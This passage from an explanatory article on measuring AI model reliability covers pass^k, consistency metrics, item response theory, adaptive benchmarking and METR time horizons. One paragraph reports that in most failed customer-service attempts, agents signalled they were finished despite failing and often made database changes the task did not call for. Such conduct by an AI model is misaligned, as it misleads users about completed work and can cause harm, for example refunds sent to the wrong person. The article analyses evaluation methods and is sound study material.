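Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Harding and Sharadin would discard refusals when judging what a model can do, but someone relying on the model gets no answer when it refuses, so it makes sense to count refusals when measuring reliability.

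### Errors in seeing and the effect of more reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the visual share at 72%. Visual errors were common partly because 58% of the prompts include pictures, but the models also handled pictures less well than text. Nine of the strongest models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

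Most models can spend more or fewer tokens on reasoning before they answer. Raising this reasoning effort from low to high increased family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but made almost no difference to some models, such as Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Carbon improved much more on mathematical and rule-following tasks (55.1% to 97.5%) than on visual ones (66.8% to 69.9%). More reasoning can catch a slip in a calculation, but it may not help much if the model has misread the picture.

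### What the choice of questions does to the scores

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied the same rule to the variants, using seven models. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. They would be the same even if models had answered a thousand ordinary easy questions correctly for every one that made it into the benchmark.

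Selecting questions that models fail can also affect comparisons between companies. Three of the seven models used for selection came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older models from the same company, the questions may be slightly harder for Gemini and Claude than for GPT. Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after the questions were complete, so the selection used their predecessors' failures. An evaluator could measure any remaining effect by adding questions chosen without reference to model answers.

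The evidence that people find the questions easy is also limited. Four people answered each candidate seed, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the seeds that at least three of them got right. People were right 90.8% of the time on those seeds, which is below the top models' scores on the whole benchmark. People did not answer the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human family score to compare with 85.8%. The benchmark is better evidence that models fail in unexpected places. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among people's best categories, but the models were weak at it.

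### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Pass^k falls when an agent is inconsistent, but also when it simply can't do the tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two. The Princeton group drew on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics |
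|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take actions in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
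| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because another group had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, with further runs in which the task was reworded or a fault occurred.

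Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Newer models matched their confidence to their success rate better and broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

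How to read these results depends on the formula for outcome consistency. For a task with success probability p, it is

(2p − 1)².

The formula gives 1 when every attempt has the same outcome and 0 when success is a coin flip. It treats success and failure alike, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score:

| p | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.03% |
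| 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

An agent whose success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 becomes far more useful with no change in its outcome consistency, while one that improves from 0 to 0.5 loses all of its consistency. Outcome consistency could therefore stay flat while agents become much more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that small models score well because larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Under this formula, a small model could also score well by failing the same tasks every time.

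Two other parts of the overall score behave similarly. An agent that always fails and always reports zero confidence gets full marks on the combined predictability score. The robustness metrics compare accuracy before and after a change, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time both times also gets full marks for robustness.

Rabanser and colleagues have a good reason to want metrics that are independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and always on the same ones, a company can find out which they are and give the others to people. It can't do that with an agent that has a 60% chance on every task. But consistency is a narrower property than dependable success, so anyone using the consistency score should read it next to accuracy or pass^k. The finding that reliability barely improved is compatible with an agent from 2026 being more likely than one from 2024 to complete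 the same task five times in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that reliability needs no separate measures because a sufficiently capable model will succeed every time. They accept that this is true of a perfect model but point out that current agents are far from perfect. The two newer benchmarks support both points. On Humanity's First Exam, where the best models score close to 100%, ranking all 18 models by pass@1 gives almost the same order as ranking them by family pass^4. On Thinkingbox, where no model averages more than 67%, the two rankings differ greatly.

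### Whether failures are independent

All these estimates of pass^k assume that attempts at a task are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely once p is fixed. Milletarì and Kundu don't test this assumption. The assumption is reasonable if every attempt starts from the same state and neither the model nor its tools change between attempts. Li and colleagues reset the database for each attempt for this reason.

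The assumption that attempts are independent can fail if a tool breaks or the provider updates the model during the test. Suppose an agent always succeeds on nine days out of ten and always fails on the tenth, when a tool is down. Its average success rate is 90%. Four attempts on four different days all succeed about 66% of the time, which is the pass^4 that independent attempts would give, but four attempts on the same day all succeed 90% of the time. An evaluator who makes all the attempts in one afternoon could therefore get a result that doesn't apply to a month of use.

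There is also some evidence on whether failures on different tasks are independent. Humanity's First Exam groups its prompts into families of four that require the same skill. If a model failed one prompt because it lacked that skill, it should tend to fail the other three as well. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues compared the real family scores with the scores expected if failures on the four prompts were independent. The real scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher. In most families where one of these models made any mistake, all its mistakes were on a single prompt.

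Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced 11. The cause is probably some detail of that prompt, not a general inability to reason about space. A developer who tested only the seed prompt would have missed this failure.

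### How many runs are enough

The estimate from groups needs at least k runs per task, and k runs are far too few to say much about one task. With Milletarì and Kundu's formula for its variance, we can work out how uncertain the estimate is for a task with p = 0.9, where the true pass^4 is 66%:

| Runs | Standard error of the pass^4 estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47 points |
| 20 | 20 points |
| 100 | 9 points |

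A model that succeeds in all twenty attempts at a task could still, at 95% confidence, have a per-attempt success rate p as low as 86%. If p were that low, the chance of succeeding in all of the next twenty attempts would be only 5%. An evaluator would need 87 successes in a row to be 95% confident that pass^20, the chance that twenty attempts all succeed, is at least 50%, and 569 to be 95% confident that it is at least 90%. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably fail at least once on some of the 231 tasks it solved every time if Li and colleagues ran each task another 20 times.

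An average over many tasks needs fewer runs per task, because the errors partly cancel out. But extra runs can't make up for a small number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 points for the average success rate. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too low. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, since knowing the exact success rate on each one would only have reduced the standard error to about 7.1 points.

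Extra tasks therefore usually help more than extra runs when comparing models, as in Yang's comparisons of trained and base models. An evaluator has to repeat a particular request many times, with different wordings, to decide whether an agent can handle it without supervision.

### When inconsistency matters less

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. A programmer who reads each suggestion from a coding assistant can reject the bad ones, so an inconsistent assistant may be annoying but still useful. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. For brainstorming, variation between attempts is an advantage.

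For short factual questions, majority voting can correct a model's occasional errors. If each answer is right 80% of the time, at least three out of five will be right 94% of the time. But voting doesn't help with prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong nearly every time.

Retries work best when a program can recognise success and a failed attempt does no harm. Customer service usually meets neither condition. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models on Thinkingbox. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, signalled that it was finished and received no error from its last tool call. Someone without access to the correct final database would have had little reason to try again. 43% of the failed attempts also left behind changes that the task did not call for. The benchmark deletes these before the next attempt, but a real company might already have sent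 a refund to the wrong person.

A company could therefore get Kimi-K3's 94% success within 20 attempts only if it could check every result perfectly and fully reset the task after each failure. Such a company might prefer Kimi-K3 to GPT-6 Astra, which never solved 147 of the tasks. A company that could do neither would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra, especially if it could identify the requests that GPT-6 Astra always gets wrong and send them to its staff.

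Agents could help with this by reporting low confidence when they are likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were generally better at this on the airline tasks. They found no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

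## Scoring models with a single latent ability

Running every task twenty times is expensive and gives a separate success rate for each task instead of one measure of the model. Psychologists developed item response theory, a family of statistical models for exams, to explain a whole pattern of right and wrong answers with one number for each test-taker and one or two for each question. The test-taker's number is their ability. It is a latent trait, meaning that statisticians can't observe it and have to infer it from the answers.

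The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

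P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

A test-taker with ability θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty b = 0 if the question's discrimination a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2. For a weaker test-taker with θ = −1, the chances are 27% and 12%. The question with the higher discrimination therefore separates the two test-takers better. The evaluation group METR uses a similar curve, but bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to do it.

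### How equal scores can give different abilities

Suppose four questions all have difficulty 0. Questions 1 and 2 have a = 2, and questions 3 and 4 have a = 0.5. Model X gets only the first two right and model Y only the last two, so both score 50%. The most likely ability for each is the value of θ at which

Σ a·u = Σ a·P(θ),

where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sums run over the questions. The left side is 4 for X and 1 for Y, which gives X an ability of +0.86 and Y an ability of −0.86. X's successes count for more because they came on questions that strong models tend to pass and weak ones tend to fail.

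Passing hard questions earns no extra credit in itself. When two models answer the same questions, the right side of the equation is the same for both, and difficulty doesn't appear on the left. In the Rasch model every a is 1, so equal scores on the same questions always give equal abilities. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions. A model that gets half its questions right has an ability of 2 if they all have b = 2, but −2 if they all have b = −2. An evaluator can therefore give each model different questions and still compare the results.

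### How Fluid Benchmarking chooses questions

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this property to test models during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when developers check progress again and again. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the published results of 102 pretrained models on a benchmark and estimate a and b for every question.
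2. Give the new model a first question, which is the same for every model.
3. Estimate its ability from its answers so far, keeping a and b fixed. The estimate treats extreme abilities as unlikely in advance, since a model with only correct answers would otherwise have an infinite ability.
4. Choose the unused question with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow down the ability. In the two-parameter model it is a²P(1 − P).
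5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget of questions runs out.

A question with discrimination a = 2 has an information value of 1 if its difficulty matches the model's ability, but only 0.07 if it is two units away. A question with a = 1 and matching difficulty has a value of 0.25. The method therefore moves to harder questions after correct answers and to easier ones after mistakes.

Hofmann and colleagues tested it on six models, with 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training, and on six benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning). They measured validity by how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same capability. They measured variance by adding up every rise and fall in a model's score during training and dividing the total by the net change from start to finish.

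| Method | Error in predicted rank | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 50 random questions | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Ability from 50 random questions | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Ability from 50 chosen questions | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Accuracy on the whole benchmark | 9.1 | 23.8 |

Lower is better in both columns. Most of the gain in validity comes from replacing accuracy with ability, and most of the fall in variance comes from choosing the questions. On MMLU, the method beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the questions. The number of questions needed for a given precision also changed during training. For one model on HellaSwag, it rose from about 20 at the start to more than 80 midway.

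The whole-benchmark variation of 23.8 calls for some caution, because accuracy on 500 random questions had a variation of only 10.2, and using more questions should reduce noise. A likely reason for the higher value is that the measure divides by the net change in accuracy. A model whose accuracy barely changed during training therefore gets a very high value, and a few such models can dominate the average.

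Another group had earlier criticized the "false promise" of item response theory because existing methods made scores more variable. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in tinyBenchmarks, which gives every model the same 100 questions. Its variation was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on 100 random questions. Choosing questions to suit each model removed the problem.

Their method also avoids mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while a set chosen by their method contained 0.01, because mislabelled questions usually have low discrimination. But valid questions can have low discrimination too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a question may correlate weakly with the total score because it tests something different. A method that favours high discrimination will rarely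 select such questions.

The estimates also depend on the models used to fit the questions. If none of the 102 models solved a question, the method can't estimate its difficulty, so it assigns all such questions the same maximum value. A much stronger model would quickly reach these questions, and its ability estimate would then be imprecise until someone refitted the questions with newer models.

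### What a 73% chance means

The formula gives a test-taker with θ = 1 a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a = 1 and b = 0, but it doesn't define what the 73% is a proportion of. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) discusses two interpretations that the statistician Paul Holland distinguished in 1990. On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, the person's answer varies by chance, and she would be correct 73% of the time if she could attempt the question repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. On the "repeated sampling" interpretation, 73% of people with her ability would always answer correctly and 27% never would, so the chance comes only from which of these people the tester happens to pick.

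The obvious difficulty with the first interpretation is that people remember questions, learn and get tired. In their 1968 textbook on test theory, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick addressed this with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. A researcher asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain so that he forgets the question, and asks again. After many rounds, the share of favourable answers is Mr. Brown's probability. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, point out that the story serves to give the word "probability" a meaning when applied to one person, and isn't evidence for the theory.

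The two interpretations are compatible if everyone with the same ability has the same chance on each question. Psychometricians call this assumption local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues argue that it doesn't follow from the rest of the theory and that nobody can test it, because that would require asking a person the same question many times and erasing their memory of it after each attempt.

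A language model can be asked again from the same state. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that an evaluator can put the same question to a fixed model in separate sessions, which makes nearly independent repetitions much easier to get than with people. Independence still isn't guaranteed, as the previous section explained. But with it, the two interpretations make different predictions. Suppose 100 models have the same ability, and the formula gives each a 73% chance on a question:

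| Result | Every model wavers | Every model has a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 73% | 73% |
| Correct at least once in four attempts | 99.5% | 73% |
| Correct on all four attempts | 29% | 73% |

Most leaderboards record only a single run, which can't distinguish the two columns. An ability estimated from such data therefore doesn't show how reliable a model is, even if it predicts average scores very well.

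Repeated runs also show that one ability isn't always enough to describe a model's performance. On the Thinkingbox business tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average, but Kimi-K3 had mixed results on about three times as many tasks. If a single ability determined each model's chance of success on every task, their similar averages would mean that they had almost the same ability, and so almost the same chance on each task. No choice of difficulties and discriminations could therefore produce both patterns of results. A one-ability model might still predict the average score of either, but for at least one of them it would be wrong about the success rate on particular tasks.

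How to interpret a 73% chance of a correct answer also depends on the test settings. For MMLU, the leaderboard that Hofmann and colleagues used compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. This involves no random draw, so a model would give essentially the same answer every time, and the 73% can only describe the share of similar models that answer correctly. If the software drew each answer at random from those probabilities, the same model's answers would vary between runs.

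### Using answer probabilities

When a model assigns a probability to each option, evaluators don't need to reduce its answer to right or wrong. Suppose one model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and each of three wrong options 0.20, while another gives the correct option 0.95. Ordinary scoring gives both models 1 point. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model uses 0.40 and 0.95 instead.

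They keep the two-parameter formula and choose the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that minimise the sum, over all answers, of

−[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)],

where P is the chance that the formula predicts and q is the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a single answer, this quantity is smallest when P = q. If q can only be 0 or 1, it becomes the usual criterion for right-or-wrong data. One analysis can therefore include both models that reveal their probabilities and models that don't.

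The value q also makes the brainwashing unnecessary. If software drew answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, the share of correct answers would approach 0.40 over many fresh attempts, and the evaluator can read that share from q without making them. This works only when the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first can reach the same answer through many different chains of thought, so no single next-token probability gives its chance of success.

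*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the success rate over repeated attempts in such cases. They tested 12 models on 120 questions with up to 2,500 attempts each, and calculated pass@k from the fitted chance P on each question. That calculation makes sense only if P is the model's own chance of success. If P were the share of similar models that always succeed, more attempts would not help.

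In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, probabilities carried much more information than right-or-wrong results. With 100 simulated models that had right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 that gave probabilities improved the estimates of the questions slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But adding a few right-or-wrong models to 100 that gave probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the simulations were designed to make them less noisy than single answers.

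Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards. One recorded probabilities and the other recorded right or wrong answers, and 22 models appeared on both. These 22 tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong results. Most of the difference seems to come from the scoring, because it shrank considerably when they counted the most probable option as the model's answer. Under that rule, the model that gave the correct option a probability of 0.40 gets full marks, but it gets less than half when scored by probability. An ability estimate therefore depends on how the model was tested and scored, and putting two sets of results on one scale doesn't make them measure the same thing.

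### A model that passes hard questions and fails easy ones

A one-ability analysis usually rests on three assumptions:

- **One dimension.** A single ability accounts for all the systematic differences between test-takers.
- **Local independence.** Among test-takers with the same ability, getting one question right doesn't make another right answer more or less likely. As *AI Cartography* (2026) puts it formally, the probability of a whole set of answers, given ability, is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers.
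- **Measurement invariance.** A question behaves in the same way for every group of test-takers. *Position* (2025) treats this as necessary for any valid comparison between groups, such as people and language models.

On a test of four questions with a = 1 and difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, an ordinary model passes the two easy questions and fails the two hard ones. An odd model does the opposite. Both have an estimated ability of exactly 0, but the formula gives a test-taker with that ability a 41% chance of producing the ordinary pattern and a 0.1% chance of producing the odd one.

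Psychometricians look for such cases with person-fit statistics. A common one, l_z, takes the log-probability of the observed answers, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. It is +0.9 for the ordinary model and −4.5 for the odd one. Four questions are too few for a real test. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) also cites the problem that l_z no longer follows a standard normal distribution when the analyst has to estimate the ability from the same answers. The usual cut-offs then need correcting.

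*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) used a similar statistic on medical benchmarks and found that weak models were much more likely to have irregular patterns. Most weak models that got at least three very hard questions right (ones that fewer than 20% of models answered correctly) scored below the threshold that marks misfit. The paper treats these successes as inconsistent with the models' overall ability and warns that an accuracy score would include them as evidence of competence. Guessing is one possible explanation. The two-parameter model has no minimum chance of success, so it predicts that a very weak model will almost never pass a hard question, even though random choice among four options would succeed a quarter of the time.

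Other explanations would break different assumptions. If the odd model had memorised the answers to the hard questions, they would be easy for it and hard for every other model, which violates invariance. If the easy questions involved pictures and the model was poor at reading them, as many otherwise strong models are, the test would be measuring two abilities. If the easy questions shared a format that sometimes caused the model to fail, its failures would not be independent. A person-fit statistic can detect the odd pattern, but someone still has to read the questions and answers to find the cause.

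Adaptive testing can make the problem harder to see. Suppose a model passes every question with a difficulty above 0 and fails every question below it. If the first question is slightly above 0, the model passes it and the harder questions that follow, and ends with a very high ability estimate. If the first question is slightly below 0, the model fails it and the easier questions that follow, and ends with a very low estimate. Either way, the test never asks questions from the other side of 0, so the model's answers look regular. Asking a few questions at every difficulty, regardless of the current estimate, would reveal the reversal.

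The assumptions hold to varying degrees in practice. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked local independence by measuring how strongly pairs of questions still correlated after accounting for ability. The average correlation was close to zero, but on HellaSwag about 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20, a common threshold for dependence. According to the paper, these pairs may share templates or topics. Dependent questions make an ability estimate look more precise than it is. In the extreme case, if every question were asked twice and got the same answer, the calculated standard error would fall by about 30% with no new evidence.

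Evidence for a single ability is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues fitted models with two to five abilities to each benchmark, but the extra abilities didn't consistently improve the fit. However, when Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU by subject, the largest component accounted for 64% of the variation in high-school psychology and only 26% in abstract algebra. It was almost 13 times as large as the next component in psychology, but less than twice as large in algebra. A single ability seems a reasonable approximation for the psychology questions, but not for the algebra ones.

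Checking invariance requires many models from each group, which are often not available. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that AI benchmarks usually have few test-takers and many questions, the opposite of human exams, and that estimates of the questions' parameters are poor with only 30 test-takers. Repeated answers from one model don't help much, because they make that model's results more precise without adding another test-taker. Leaderboards can have thousands of entries, but many are variants of the same few models and so aren't independent. Hofmann and colleagues left out fine-tuned and merged models for this reason.

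### Whether ability is a cause or a summary

A score of θ = 1 could reflect something inside a model that makes it answer correctly, or it could only describe where the model stands among other models. Borsboom and colleagues argue that estimating an ability makes sense only if there is a true value to be right or wrong about. They contrast a personality trait, dominance, with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise changes a person's status, but status doesn't cause the pay rise. The usual test model instead assumes that the trait causes the answers, so dominant people are more likely to say that they try to control others.

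A good statistical fit to a model with a single latent ability doesn't show that the ability exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the results as answers to questions. The data fitted the Rasch model perfectly, although no ability was involved.

They also argue that even a real trait may explain only differences between people. Suppose Einstein has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in memory, tries rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. "Intelligence" isn't one of these steps, though it may explain why Einstein scores higher than John. Comparing different people can't show what happens inside any one of them.

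The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if ability causes differences in a population, changing it must affect at least one individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a latent trait gives only a person's position relative to others. If John is one standard deviation above average, he can fall to the average because his own intelligence declines or because everyone else's rises. Borsboom doesn't find a purely relative interpretation plausible or desirable, but he argued that the statistics don't rule it out.

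The reply applies to leaderboards, where analysts often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If adding stronger models raises the average by one unit, a model with θ = 1 drops to 0 even though the model hasn't changed. The difficulty of each question also drops by one unit, so the predicted chance of a correct answer stays the same. That prediction doesn't depend on the population of models, although θ does, and an evaluator can check it by giving the model the question.

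Researchers can also change a language model and test it again, which allows experiments that are impossible with people. If a single ability caused all of a model's answers, raising that ability would raise its chance of success on every question with positive discrimination. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In Yang's experiments, a base model solved two competition problems equally often, but after training, the resulting ProRL model solved one much more often and never solved the other. If both problems have positive discrimination, a change in a single ability can't explain both results.

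Fluid Benchmarking also takes the step from population to individual that Borsboom and colleagues warn about. Hofmann and colleagues estimated the questions' parameters from differences between 102 models, then used them to follow changes within one model. When they tried a single ability for all six benchmarks, the estimate for a model called Amber-6.7B rose during training even as its performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, got worse. Most models that are better at other things are also better on many of these questions, so the general trend hid the decline. They then fitted each benchmark separately.

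However, Truong and colleagues analysed 6,612 saved versions of models on ten benchmarks and found that ability rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. So θ tracks something developers can control that affects answers to many questions at once. But the computing power is the cause here, and θ may only summarise its effects on the answers.

The statistical method can also make a model's estimated ability depend on how other models behave. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates ability from the length of a model's reasoning as well as from its answers. Among the more than 80 models tested, stronger ones tended to reason at greater length, so if two models get exactly the same questions right, the one that writes more gets a higher estimate. Including length improves predictions on average and ranks models differently from ordinary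 item response theory. But the higher estimate relies on a pattern across models, and a particular model might write more without being more capable.

Whether θ is a cause of the scores or a summary of them affects what counts as a valid test. Hofmann and colleagues call a benchmark score valid if it predicts results on a similar benchmark. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, require that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Fluid Benchmarking's rank predictions meet the first standard but can't show that the second is met, because two benchmarks may agree if both reward the same test-taking habits. Prediction is usually enough for choosing between models or monitoring a training run. But to conclude that a model's failure on a dangerous task reflects a general lack of ability, an evaluator needs evidence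 about that model on that kind of task, because a model with a low θ can still pass some of the hardest questions.

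## Measuring ability by the length of tasks a model completes

METR measures a model's ability in hours of human working time, using a curve that relates the model's success to the time human experts need for each task. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a particular chance of success. Hours are more useful to a manager deciding whether to give a model a day's work than an ability of θ = 1, which has no natural unit. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may need only twenty minutes for a two-hour task, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

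### From timed experts to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most of 2026, METR used 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from about a second to 30 hours to complete.

1. Skilled professionals attempt a task against the clock, usually with the same instructions as the agent.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. If one expert succeeds in one hour and another in four, t is two hours.
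3. After choosing a harness on a separate set of tasks, METR has the agent attempt each task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's record to the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to the formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is

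h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but one has β = 0.6 and the other β = 1:

| Task length | Success with β = 0.6 | Success with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

The first model's 80% horizon is about 71 minutes and the second's is three hours. The relative difference is much larger at 99%, where the horizons are 20 seconds and seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

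### What a 50% horizon hides

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. METR interprets the 50% horizon as something between an even chance on every task of about that length and an ability to do half of them but not the others. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

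If we assume GPT-5 will always solve the tasks it solved every time and has a 50% chance on each mixed task, it would solve 65% of these tasks at least once in four attempts and 35% on all four. With a 50% chance on every task, the figures would be 94% and 6%. The true split is probably a little less sharp than METR's thirds suggest, because a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of solving it six times in a row.

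Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models across the whole task suite. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. That share would have been about 60% if the task's length determined the model's chance of success and the attempts were independent. Two tasks of the same length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a given model. Someone with a particular two-hour task would learn more from having the model try it a few times than from the model's time horizon.

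### One model, several horizons

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its own results depended on statistical choices. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11h 59m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9h |
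| Standard method with a correction for errors in task lengths | 7h 38m |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of task, in which case a handful of tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

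In the third row of the table, improving the model's record shortened its 50% horizon because of the way METR fits the curve. A failure on a task that the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure on a task with an even chance. A few failures on one-minute tasks therefore flatten the best-fit curve, lowering the predicted chance of success on short tasks. The flatter curve also falls more slowly across long tasks, where the suite has few tasks to constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

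METR tried other curves that are less sensitive to such slips. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then tested how well each curve predicted a model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The original formula with the same β for every model predicted them best. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so it adds no information about how models differ in reliability. Differences in the published ratios of the two horizons may therefore be mostly noise.

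All the figures in the table are compatible with the uncertainty METR reported from the start. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

### How long the tasks really take

The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual experts' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When no usable time exists, METR relies on an expert's estimate of the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have lengths that were estimated this way.

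These errors don't cancel out at the top of the suite, because the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too long. A model that solves them therefore gets credit for too many hours. METR's correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40% with the standard curve, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

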